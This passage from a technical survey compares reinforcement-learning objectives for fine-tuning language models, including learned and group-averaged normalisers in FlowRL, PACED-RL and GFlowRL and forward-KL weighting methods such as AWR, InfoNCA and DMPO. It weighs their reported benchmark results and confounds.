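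If a trainer fitted the network perfectly before each policy update, the joint loss would become the log-variance loss. The network therefore works like a group average that also uses evidence from earlier steps and similar prompts, which makes its output less noisy but out of date.

In the running example at β = 0.1, suppose the policy's accuracy rises steadily from 10% to 50% over ten visits to the prompt, with eight responses each time. The correct output rises from 1 to 4.49. A network that averaged all ten visits would output about 2.8, which is 1.7 too low. Averaging only the latest eight responses avoids this bias but has a standard error of 1.4. Including old responses therefore doesn't help here, though it would if the policy changed more slowly.

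### FlowRL

FlowRL, which Zhu and colleagues released in September 2025, extended the learned normaliser to long mathematical reasoning. To estimate the normaliser, it averages the language model's final-layer hidden states over the prompt's tokens and passes the result through a randomly initialised three-layer network as wide as the language model. The loss also includes length normalisation and clipped importance weights, and the software treats the weights as constants when computing gradients.

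Zhu and colleagues justify the loss by its on-policy link to the gradient of KL(π || π*). That link holds whatever the network outputs, so it gives no reason to learn Z.

FlowRL samples eight responses per prompt and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This leaves the network very little to learn. The standardised rewards average zero in every group, so the correct output for fresh responses is minus the average log-ratio per token. At the start of training, this output is exactly zero for both easy and hard prompts.

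FlowRL averaged 35.6% on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 32.5% for GRPO and 32.0% for PPO. With the 32-billion-parameter model, FlowRL averaged 48.4%, GRPO 38.3% and PPO 43.3%. On programming tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a Codeforces rating of 1,549 with FlowRL and 1,314 with GRPO.

The GRPO baseline looks weak. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score only from 54.5 to 57.1, whereas GRPO reached 73.2 with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size in Brantley and colleagues' experiments, which used different training data. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later found GRPO ahead of FlowRL instead, with average scores of 37.2 and 36.5 on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and 29.1 and 27.1 on a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

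Zhu and colleagues' ablations don't isolate the network's effect. Removing the importance weights lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 35.6 to 26.7, a drop larger than the method's whole gain over GRPO. Setting β to 0.2, 0.1, 0.067 and 0.033 gave averages of 31.3, 34.4, 35.6 and 35.1, respectively.

### Using the learned value to choose prompts

Kim and colleagues found a use for the learned value that doesn't depend on its being the true log-normaliser. Their method, PACED-RL, makes two changes to FlowRL's target. It replaces π_ref with the policy that generated the current batch, π_old, and it keeps the rewards at 0 and 1. The fixed-policy result then becomes

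β log Z_φ(x) = p(x) + β KL(π_old || π),

where p(x) is the accuracy of π_old on the prompt. The policy moves so little in each step that the last term stayed below 0.004 in their measurements. Dropping it makes the learned value an estimate of accuracy.

The true normaliser would be useless for this purpose. The table uses PACED-RL's β of 0.05.

| Accuracy of π_old | Fully trained network's β log Z_φ | True β log Z |
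|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.770 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.885 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.965 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.995 |

The change of reference is also necessary. With the original π_ref, the network would learn J(π), so a policy with 100% accuracy on the running example would appear 88.5% accurate. But with the new reference, no penalty ties the final policy to the original model. The regression target for the log-ratio becomes (r − p)/β, so PACED-RL is close to the mean-reward update used for the Kimi models, with a network predicting the mean.

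Before each step, PACED-RL evaluates the network on the whole dataset of about 40,000 prompts and selects the 128 whose predicted accuracy is closest to 50%. Prompts of this difficulty tend to produce groups with both right and wrong answers. With eight responses, the chance that all have the same reward is under 1% at an accuracy of 50%, but 43% at an accuracy of 10%. Evaluating the network takes 0.11 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 370 seconds for the full training step. This is fast because the trainer computes the network's inputs, which are embeddings from the frozen base model, only once.

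PACED-RL also replays correct responses from prompts where the predicted and observed accuracies differ most. Kim and colleagues argue that this calibrates the network. But the buffer contains only correct responses, so replaying them pushes the predicted accuracy towards 1, even for prompts where it was already too high.

The predictions are good enough for a rough ranking. Their correlation with observed accuracy stayed above 0.5 after about 20 steps. A harder test paired problems with slightly edited versions that are much more difficult. The network predicted lower accuracy for the more difficult version in 65% to 70% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

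The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Dynamic Sampling and LILO generate responses to extra prompts and discard the less informative prompts, while MoPPS predicts each prompt's accuracy from its past results.

| Method | Responses generated, relative to GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 29.1 | 37.2 |
| FlowRL | 1 | 27.1 | 36.5 |
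| MoPPS | 1 | 30.4 | 38.6 |
| Dynamic Sampling | 2–2.5 | 31.2 | 39.4 |
| LILO | 4 | 31.2 | 40.1 |
| PACED-RL | 1 | 32.1 | 40.1 |

PACED-RL matches or beats methods that generate two to four times as many responses. For every method, Kim and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the scores are somewhat inflated. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's relative gains are 20% over GRPO and 15% over FlowRL. Kim and colleagues attribute gains of 29.1% and 40.0% to this model, but their table shows those gains for the smaller one.

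On programming tasks, PACED-RL matched GRPO's best HumanEval+ score in 49% of the time GRPO took, and its best LiveCodeBench score in 67%. Discarding prompts worked badly on these tasks because running the tests for extra programs is slow.

Without replay, PACED-RL's average on the smaller model falls from 32.1 to 30.2, about the same as MoPPS. This suggests that the network selects prompts about as well as a record of past results does, and that replay accounts for the remaining gain.

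Kim and colleagues also trained FlowRL with a group average instead of the network. This version learned faster and reached higher accuracy than the original, but was less accurate than PACED-RL. They conclude that learning the normaliser is better than estimating it from the group. The comparison doesn't support that, because PACED-RL also selects prompts and replays responses. A trainer could use a group average in the loss and still have a separate network predict accuracy.

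### The case against a learned normaliser

Liu and colleagues argue in their July 2026 paper on GFlowRL that the network is unnecessary and makes training unstable. The policy starts from a pretrained model and needs only small changes, while the network starts from random values and must learn within a few hundred updates. Training for 421 steps with 512 prompts per batch covers the set of about 17,400 prompts roughly 12 times.

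The first test replaced the network's output with random numbers from a normal distribution whose mean of 0.5 and standard deviation of 1 were chosen to match the outputs of a trained FlowRL network. The average on the six mathematics benchmarks was 36.19 with random numbers, compared with about 35.6 with the network. In a smaller experiment, where the target was a mixture of three Gaussians in 100 dimensions, both versions were still producing nearly uniform samples after 500 steps, and neither had found the three peaks.

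By the baseline argument, such noise should do no harm on-policy. In FlowRL, the noise is also small. In any group with both right and wrong answers, the standardised rewards have a mean square of 1, and dividing them by β = 0.067 raises this to 225. The random numbers have a mean square of 1.25, so at the start of training they add about half a percent to the average squared residual.

(Length normalisation makes the baseline argument inexact. The average of ∇ log π(y|x)/|y| over the policy's own responses is the gradient of the average of 1/|y|, which is zero only if the policy cannot change that average. An output that is consistently too high therefore pushes the policy towards longer responses, and one that is too low pushes it towards shorter ones.)

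The test shows that FlowRL's network contributes little on a 7-billion-parameter model. It is weaker evidence about learned normalisers in general, because standardising the rewards had already removed what the network could have learned. But an appendix reports that the network did better than the noise on the 32-billion-parameter model, scoring 48.4 against 44.7.

The second piece of evidence is FlowRL's public training log. The median gradient norm was about 1,100, but the norm exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, beginning at step 106, and peaked at 9.6 × 10^16. The norm averaged 0.24 for GRPO and 0.07 for GFlowRL, and never exceeded 6.2 for either.

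These spikes do not produce correspondingly large updates, because the listed settings cap the gradient norm at 1. The trainer scales a gradient of norm 1,100 and one of norm 10^16 down to the same length. The damage comes from the direction of the update. If the norm includes the network's own parameters, a spike in their gradient would also shrink the policy's share of the update almost to nothing, wasting that step. The log is not enough to determine which of these happened.

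The evidence is stronger for larger models. Liu and colleagues report that FlowRL failed to converge on two mixture-of-experts models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. GFlowRL trained stably on both and averaged 78.3 and 83.4 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 75.8 and 82.4 for GRPO. On the larger model, GFlowRL trained for 30 steps and GRPO for 100.

### What else changed in GFlowRL

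GFlowRL replaces the network with a group average of r/β minus the log-ratio, and does not differentiate through that average. It scored 40.92 with the 7-billion-parameter model and 50.4 with the 32-billion-parameter model, which were 5.3 and 2.0 points higher than FlowRL. The group average was one of several changes, so it may not account for all of the gains.

The most important of the others is a limit on the residual. GFlowRL evaluates the residual at the sampling policy, clips it between −ε_low and +ε_high, and then adds the change in the log-ratio since sampling. The residual is zero at the target, so the clipping does not move the optimum. Liu and colleagues set ε_low below ε_high. In their formulas, a negative residual raises a response's probability, so this choice limits increases more tightly than decreases. They say it has the opposite effect, letting correct responses gain probability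 faster than others lose it.

Without the clipping, the average fell from 40.92 to 37.02, but part of this 3.9-point drop may come from shorter training. Liu and colleagues state that their ablations ran for 100 steps, and in the sweep over β the clipped version with the same default β scored only 38.2. If the unclipped run was also short, removing the clipping could account for as little as 1.2 points of the drop. If it accounts for all 3.9, about 1.4 points of the lead over FlowRL are left for everything else.

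The unclipped run supports the explanation given for the gradient spikes. Its average gradient norm was 0.6, still more than a thousand times below FlowRL's median, so clipping alone cannot explain why GFlowRL is stable.

The sweep varied β on the 7-billion-parameter model.

| β | 1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowRL's average accuracy | 37.9 | 37.2 | 38.2 | 37.7 | 36.4 |

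Liu and colleagues describe an inverted U, with scores within 0.5 points of the best from β = 1 to β = 0.1, but the score at β = 0.2 is a full point below the best. Overall, β still seems to matter little. Clipping may be the reason, because once a residual reaches the limit, lowering β further no longer changes the size of the update. The listed hyperparameters include clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28. If these limits apply to the residual, every response in an evenly split group would start beyond them at every β in the table.

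The comparison with FlowRL has other confounds. FlowRL's scores in Liu and colleagues' tables are identical to those in Zhu and colleagues' paper, so they come from runs with eight responses per prompt. GFlowRL used 16. The two papers also list different sampling settings for evaluation. FlowRL limits importance weights from above and below, while GFlowRL limits them only from above.

Another problem is that the printed formula for the group average uses the log-ratio of the whole response, while the residual uses the log-ratio per token. If the average log-ratio were 10 for responses of 1,000 tokens, the group average would be about 10 too low, and training would raise the probability of nearly every response. Since GFlowRL trains well, the code probably divides both log-ratios by length.

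Another result is hard to reconcile with the noise test. In an appendix, a version with a constant log Z scored 25.34, barely above the untrained model's 23.02. But the random numbers in the noise test are also a constant, 0.5, with noise added, and the version using them scored 36.19. Some other difference must explain the gap. The constant version may have lacked importance weights, since FlowRL scored 26.7 without them.

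Learning the normaliser isn't necessary for diverse solutions either. On a scale of 1 to 5, an AI judge rated the diversity of solutions at 1.21 for GRPO, 2.64 for FlowRL and 3.93 for GFlowRL.

### A defence from diffusion language models

Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui defended the learned normaliser in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (May 2026), two months before the GFlowRL paper. They work with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked response and fill in tokens over several steps, in no fixed order. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same text. They argue that ordinary reinforcement learning causes "trajectory locking", in which training reinforces whichever sequences the model happens to sample first and the model gradually loses other ways of reaching correct answers.

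TraFL trains an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on the squared residual and estimates log Z with a two-layer network. Diffusion models do not provide the exact probability of a response, so TraFL masks random sets of tokens, has the model predict them, and uses the average log-probability of the correct tokens as a substitute.

Ahmadi and colleagues defend the learned Z by criticising an earlier method, DMPO, which weights each response by its exponentiated reward and divides by the sum over the current batch. They object that this sum covers only the responses the model sampled. As the model's output narrows, so does the range of responses in the sum, and missing solutions receive no training signal. They say a learned Z avoids the problem because it receives a gradient at every step, whichever responses appear.

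This argument is weaker than it looks, because the network's gradient updates only the network and doesn't directly change the probability of a missing solution. With either kind of normaliser, a response outside the batch gains or loses probability only indirectly, through shared parameters and because probabilities sum to one. The log-ratio in the residual does resist narrowing, since it grows for responses that become too common, but that term is also present when the normaliser is a group average.

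The experiments don't test the argument either. TraFL was the only method to improve on the untrained model in all eight combinations of benchmark and response length, with an average gain of 2.0 points in the chance that at least one of five attempts is correct. On MATH500 with responses of up to 256 tokens, that chance rose from 50.2% to 54.6%. An AI judge also found more variety among TraFL's correct solutions than among those of the untrained model or ESPO, one of the two competing methods. But both competing methods maximise reward instead of fitting a target policy. Ahmadi and colleagues quote DMPO's published scores only for context, and did not train a version of TraFL with a group average or with noise.

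### Reconciling the findings

The methods differ in how much the network has to learn. The last column gives the network's correct output at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Rewards | Correct output at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO | Usually one, from existing data | Raw | Average reward/β |
| FlowRL | 8, newly sampled | Mean subtracted, scaled | 0 for every prompt |
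| PACED-RL | 8, newly sampled, plus replay | 0 or 1 | Accuracy/β, from 0 to 20 |
| TraFL | 5, newly sampled | Mean subtracted | 0 for every prompt |

In FlowRL and TraFL, the trainer has already subtracted the group's mean reward, so the network only has to predict the average log-ratio. This is why noise could replace the network's predictions in FlowRL with little harm. PACED-RL uses the predictions to choose prompts, so replacing them with noise would make that choice random.

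TraFL has one reason to need a more accurate estimate of log Z than FlowRL. The baseline argument requires the exact log-probability, whose gradient averages to zero over the model's own responses. The gradient of TraFL's substitute generally doesn't average to zero, so an error in log Z can change the expected update even on-policy. However, a group average might provide the needed accuracy just as well as a learned network.

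Stability probably depends on the training setup as much as on the network. TraFL makes one update per batch, evaluates with responses of at most 512 tokens, and stops the network's gradient from reaching the language model. PACED-RL uses fixed embeddings as input to its network, trains the network with a separate optimiser at 100 times the policy's learning rate, and limits responses to 3,072 tokens. FlowRL trains on responses of up to 8,192 tokens and scales up its rewards. When only one response in a group of eight is correct, the reward term for that response is about 40, so a single residual can be very large even without any error from the network.

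Nobody has yet compared a learned normaliser with a group average while holding the rewards, clipping and number of responses fixed. The comparison would be most informative on old data with raw rewards, where an error in log Z changes the expected gradient. A group average can't be used on datasets with one response per prompt, like those DRO was designed for.

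## Weighting responses by exponentiated reward

A trainer can also fit the target policy by imitation, weighting each sampled response by exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x). An error in Z(x) that stays the same for a given prompt then changes only how much that prompt influences training, whereas in the squared residual an error in log Z(x) shifts the target for every response. But most methods estimate Z(x) from the small group of responses they are training on, so the error varies from group to group, which can change what the model learns.

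### Reversing the divergence

Maximising J minimises KL(π || π*), the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own responses. The forward KL divergence averages over the target's responses instead:

KL(π* || π) = E[log π*(y|x) − log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π*.

The policy affects only the second term, so minimising this divergence amounts to maximum likelihood, or ordinary supervised training, on samples from π*. Nobody can sample from π* directly, but importance weights make reference samples a substitute:

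L = −E[(exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x)) log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_ref.

Both divergences are zero only when π = π*. If the network can't represent the target, or training stops early, they favour different policies. Suppose that in the running example at β = 0.1, correct answers come in two equally common forms.

| Policy | Reverse KL(π ‖ π*) | Forward KL(π* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the first form for 99.98% of its correct answers | 0.69 | 3.56 |
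| Uses both forms equally, but is wrong 10% of the time | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The second form makes up half of the target. As the model stops producing it, the reverse KL never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, but the forward KL grows without limit. Fitting with forward KL therefore preserves variety better but allows more wrong answers.

### Leaving the normaliser out

For a single prompt, 1/Z(x) multiplies the whole gradient, so leaving it out changes the step size but not the optimum. But a language model shares its parameters across prompts, and without 1/Z(x) each prompt's influence is proportional to Z(x).

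At β = 0.1, Z is 2,204 for the running example, 17,621 for a prompt that the reference model solves 80% of the time, and 23 for one it solves 0.1% of the time. The easy prompt therefore has 8 times the influence of the running example and about 765 times that of the hardest prompt. Adding 0.5 to every reward for one prompt would multiply its influence by 148 without changing its target policy.

Suppose a shared network must give the 10% and 80% prompts the same accuracy. At β = 0.5, their targets are 45% and 97%. Training converges to the average of these targets, 71%, with the exact normalisers and to 86% without them.

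### Normalising within the group

The usual alternative divides each weight by the sum over the sampled group:

w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β).

This is a softmax of r/β with the group's own Ẑ as the normaliser, so the weights in every group sum to 1. In the running example at β = 0.1, if a group of 16 has one correct response, that response gets 99.9% of the weight.

In 18.5% of groups, all 16 responses are wrong. Each then gets a weight of 1/16, so training pushes the model toward the 16 failures together as strongly as it would toward a success in another group. With the exact normaliser, the failures' total weight would be 1/2,204 instead of 1.

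The effective sample size, 1/Σw_i², estimates how many equally weighted responses would be as informative as the weighted group. It is 1.001 for the group with one success, and 7.2 for the same group at β = 0.5. For the group with no success it is 16, the highest possible value, so this measure can't detect the problem.

Self-normalised estimates have a bias of order 1/N. For the average of a quantity f(y), such as accuracy, the leading term is

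bias ≈ −(1/N) E[(exp(r/β)/Z)² (f(y) − f*)], with y drawn from π_ref,

where f* is the average of f under the target. At β = 0.5 and N = 16, this formula gives a bias in the estimated accuracy of −0.060, close to the true −0.062. At β = 0.1 it gives −0.0003, but the true bias is −0.185, almost all of it from groups with no correct response.

At low temperatures, nearly all the weight goes to the best response in the group, so training on fresh groups from the reference policy fits the distribution of the best of 16 responses instead of π*. Accuracy converges to 81% in the running example and to 15% on a prompt that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, although π* has an accuracy above 99% in both cases.

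### Hard prompts and noisy rewards

Forward KL should help most on hard prompts. The table shows the expected first update to the log-odds of a correct answer at β = 0.1, for a policy with one adjustable logit.

| Reference accuracy | Forward KL, exact Z | Forward KL, softmax over 16 | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.099 |
| 0.1% | 0.96 | 0.015 | 0.010 |

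With the exact normaliser, the forward-KL update stays large however rare success is, because the weight on each success grows proportionally as successes become rarer. Normalising within the group removes most of this advantage, because it caps each response's weight at 1.

The larger update is no more reliable. With rewards of 0 or 1, both gradients come almost entirely from correct responses, so their noise relative to their size is about the same. With a reward model, the forward-KL weights are much noisier when rewards have a long tail, because they depend exponentially on the reward, while the reverse-KL gradient depends on it linearly.

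### Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal introduced reward-weighted regression for robot control in 2007. In each round, the method samples actions from the current policy and fits a new policy to them by weighted maximum likelihood. Each action's weight is exp(r/β), where r is the total reward that followed the action. The current policy serves as the reference, and the weights omit the normaliser.

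Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, subtract a learned value V from the reward before exponentiating. Their formula for the optimal policy contains a normaliser for each state of the robot, but their training loss omits it. The omission would be exact if V were the soft value V*, because exp((r − V*)/β) equals exp(r/β)/Z. But they fit V to the mean reward, so subtracting it cancels only part of the normaliser. The table treats each prompt as a state and shows the factor by which omitting the remaining part multiplies that prompt's gradient.

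| | β = 0.5, no baseline | β = 0.5, mean reward | β = 0.1, no baseline | β = 0.1, mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% prompt | 1.64 | 1.34 | 2,204 | 811 |
| 80% prompt | 6.11 | 1.23 | 17,621 | 5.9 |

The baseline makes the two prompts almost equally influential at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 it overcorrects and gives the hard prompt 137 times the influence of the easy one.

Large weights can also make gradients explode, so Peng and colleagues cap them, which changes the target. On the hard prompt at β = 0.1, a correct answer has a weight of exp(9), or about 8,100. Capping it at 10 would lower the target's accuracy from 99.96% to 75%.

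On a simulated four-legged robot, the average return was 181 for reward-weighted regression, 5,067 for the advantage-weighted version, and 5,909 for soft actor-critic, a strong off-policy method. On a humanoid, the returns were 509, 4,996 and 8,048. The advantage-weighted version also reuses old data, so these scores don't show the effect of the baseline alone. But in separate ablations, Peng and colleagues found that removing either the baseline or the old data noticeably hurt performance.

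The method does not require the probability of an action under the policy that produced it, because the mixture of policies in the data serves as the reference. This makes it easy to use on existing datasets. However, it does not keep a language model close to its original weights unless the data came from the original model.

### Distributional policy gradients

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) applied forward-KL fitting to text models under the name distributional policy gradient. The trainer samples from a proposal μ and multiplies each ∇ log π(y|x) by π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β)/μ(y|x). The proposal can be the current policy or a separate one.

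In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman use the method to control properties of GPT-2's output, such as making every text about sports and having half of them mention a female character. They give each property a coefficient and replace r/β with the sum of the coefficients for the properties a text has. They adjust the coefficients until self-normalised averages over GPT-2 samples reach the desired percentages, then train a policy to match the resulting target.

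Their model writes without a prompt, so there is only one Z, and leaving it out of the update only rescales the learning rate. They estimate Z by importance sampling to measure how far the policy is from the target. When the policy gets closer to the target than the proposal is, it becomes the new proposal, which evens out the weights and speeds up convergence. Even this comparison doesn't depend on an accurate Z, because

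KL(π* || π) − KL(π* || μ) = (1/Z) E[(π_ref exp(r/β)/μ)(log μ − log π)], with y drawn from μ,

and a positive Z can't change the sign.

*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) treats the weight as a reward and subtracts a baseline to reduce variance. When the proposal is the current policy, the expected weight is Z, so Z is a natural baseline. Subtracting Z from the weight and dividing by Z gives π*(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1. This is positive for responses the policy produces too rarely, negative for those it produces too often, and zero for every response when the policy matches the target.

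In a text-infilling test by Zhao and colleagues, a distributional policy gradient reached a much lower forward KL than PPO, which supports the claim of better coverage.

### InfoNCA and NCA

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, apply a softmax to both sides of the loss. For K scored responses to one prompt, with log-ratios h_i, the InfoNCA loss is

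L = −Σ_i softmax(r/α)_i log softmax(b h)_i.

The first softmax turns rewards into soft labels, and the second turns log-ratios into predictions. The loss is smallest when h_i − h_j = (r_i − r_j)/(αb) for every pair, so the target's temperature is β = αb. With two responses, the loss approaches the DPO loss as α goes to zero.

The first update to each response is proportional to its label minus its prediction. With one correct response in four and α = 0.5, the labels are 71% for the correct response and 10% for each wrong one, while every prediction starts at 25%. Training therefore raises the prediction for the correct response and lowers the others. If all four responses are wrong, the labels and predictions are all 25% and nothing changes, so InfoNCA doesn't train the model to imitate wrong responses.

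Raising K from 2 to 4 improved InfoNCA's MT-bench score from 7.38 to 7.63. The benefit of a larger K more likely comes from comparing more responses than from a better estimate of Z(x), which is the explanation Chen and colleagues give. Replacing the estimate with the exact value would only rescale each group's loss, leaving its minimum unchanged.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and compared several ways of using the dataset's four scored responses per prompt. The last column gives the win rate against standard DPO in human comparisons.

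| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Win rate against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best response against a random one | 7.34 | 90.6 | 50.0 |
| DPO, best response against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA has the best benchmark scores, but DPO does about as well in the human comparisons when it pairs the best response with each of the others.

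NCA, the second method in the table, also fixes the level of each log-ratio. It uses noise-contrastive estimation, but without the free parameter for Z that Martino describes, because the policy's probabilities already sum to one. Its loss for a group is

L = −Σ_i [softmax(r/α)_i log σ(b h_i) + (1/K) log σ(−b h_i)],

and setting the derivative to zero gives b h_i = r_i/α − log Ẑ, where Ẑ is the group's average of exp(r/α). An error in Ẑ therefore shifts the optimum, as it does in the squared residual. With α = 0.5, b = 1 and one correct response in four, the targets are +1.05 and −0.95 instead of the exact +1.51 and −0.49.

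As with RPO, Ẑ wouldn't converge to Z on UltraFeedback even with more responses. But the best response in a group always has a target of at least zero, which should stop preferred responses from becoming less likely. In a test on pairs of reasoning solutions, the preferred solutions became more likely under NCA and less likely under DPO. On eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 before this training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, the averages were 56.3, 50.1 and 57.9.

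### DMPO for diffusion language models

*Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies forward KL to models that fill in masked tokens. The method, DMPO, samples 16 responses per prompt from a recent copy of the policy, μ, and weights them by a softmax of r/β + log π_ref − log μ. It then trains the model to reconstruct masked versions of the responses in proportion to these weights.

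The weights don't depend on the current policy, so the trainer can reuse a batch without recalculating them. Training stayed stable with up to 24 updates per batch. However, the listed settings sample tokens at temperature 0 or 0.2, so the responses don't follow the distribution that the weights assume.

Zhu and colleagues recognise that a softmax over a small group promotes bad responses along with good ones, at the expense of responses outside the group. When they trained on Sudoku puzzles with small batches, the model didn't improve at all. Their remedy multiplies the weights by 16, so that they average 1, and subtracts one of three baselines:

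- The group baseline is 1 for every response. In the running example at β = 0.1, one success in a fresh group of 16 reference responses gets a weight of +15, and each failure gets −1.
- The individual baseline is a second softmax with the sign of the reward reversed, so the worst responses get the largest penalty.
- The model baseline is a softmax of log π − log μ, using the current policy π.

All three made training work. Each makes the weights in a group sum to zero, which removes the direct pressure on unsampled responses. This partly answers Ahmadi and colleagues' objection that DMPO's normaliser covers only the responses in the batch.

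Only the model baseline clearly keeps the policy at the target π* when training reuses data. If each response has its own logit, exact weights with a baseline of 1 move that logit in proportion to π*(y|x) − μ(y|x), whatever the current policy is. The logits keep moving until the trainer collects a new batch, even if the policy has already reached π*. The model baseline replaces μ with π here, so the logits stop moving once the policy reaches π*. The individual baseline keeps pushing the policy towards higher rewards even when both the policy and the samples match π*.

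The main experiments nevertheless used the group baseline on three benchmarks and the individual baseline on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model with responses of up to 256 tokens.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Best competing method | DMPO | DMPO after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.8 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| MATH500 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
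| Countdown | 14.5 | 67.2 | 80.9 | 67.2 |
| Sudoku | 6.1 | 24.2 | 63.8 | 25.7 |

The gains over competing methods are large on the puzzles but negligible on mathematics. Starting from a model with supervised training removed almost all of the advantage on both puzzles. Those runs used the individual baseline throughout, which may explain part of the drop on Sudoku but not on Countdown.

On Countdown, DMPO matched the reward of d1, an earlier method based on GRPO, with 31% of the compute. Its responses also had higher entropy throughout training than those of d1's reinforcement learning stage. The higher entropy fits the expectation that forward KL preserves variety, but the methods also differ in how they estimate probabilities and reuse data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence's direction.

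### Weighting only correct responses

As β approaches zero with 0/1 rewards, the exact weights become equal for all correct responses and zero for wrong ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a penalty called CoKL from this case. Writing π⁺ for a policy restricted to its correct responses,

KL(π_ref⁺ || π) = KL(π_ref⁺ || π⁺) − log(accuracy of π).

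CoKL keeps only the first term on the right, which preserves the relative frequencies of different correct solutions, and GRPO raises the accuracy. In the running example, the combined optimum is 100% accurate, while the ordinary KL penalty at β = 0.5 limits accuracy to 45%.

The trainer estimates the penalty by imitating correct reference responses and subtracting the same gradient for the current policy's correct responses. The correct responses in each group share the weight equally, and if a group has none, all its weights are zero. This rule also avoids most of the bias from normalising within a group. In the running example at β = 0.1, skipping groups with no correct response raises the accuracy at convergence from 81% to 99.96%, the same as the target. The normaliser then again mainly affects how much each prompt influences training, because harder prompts contribute to fewer updates.
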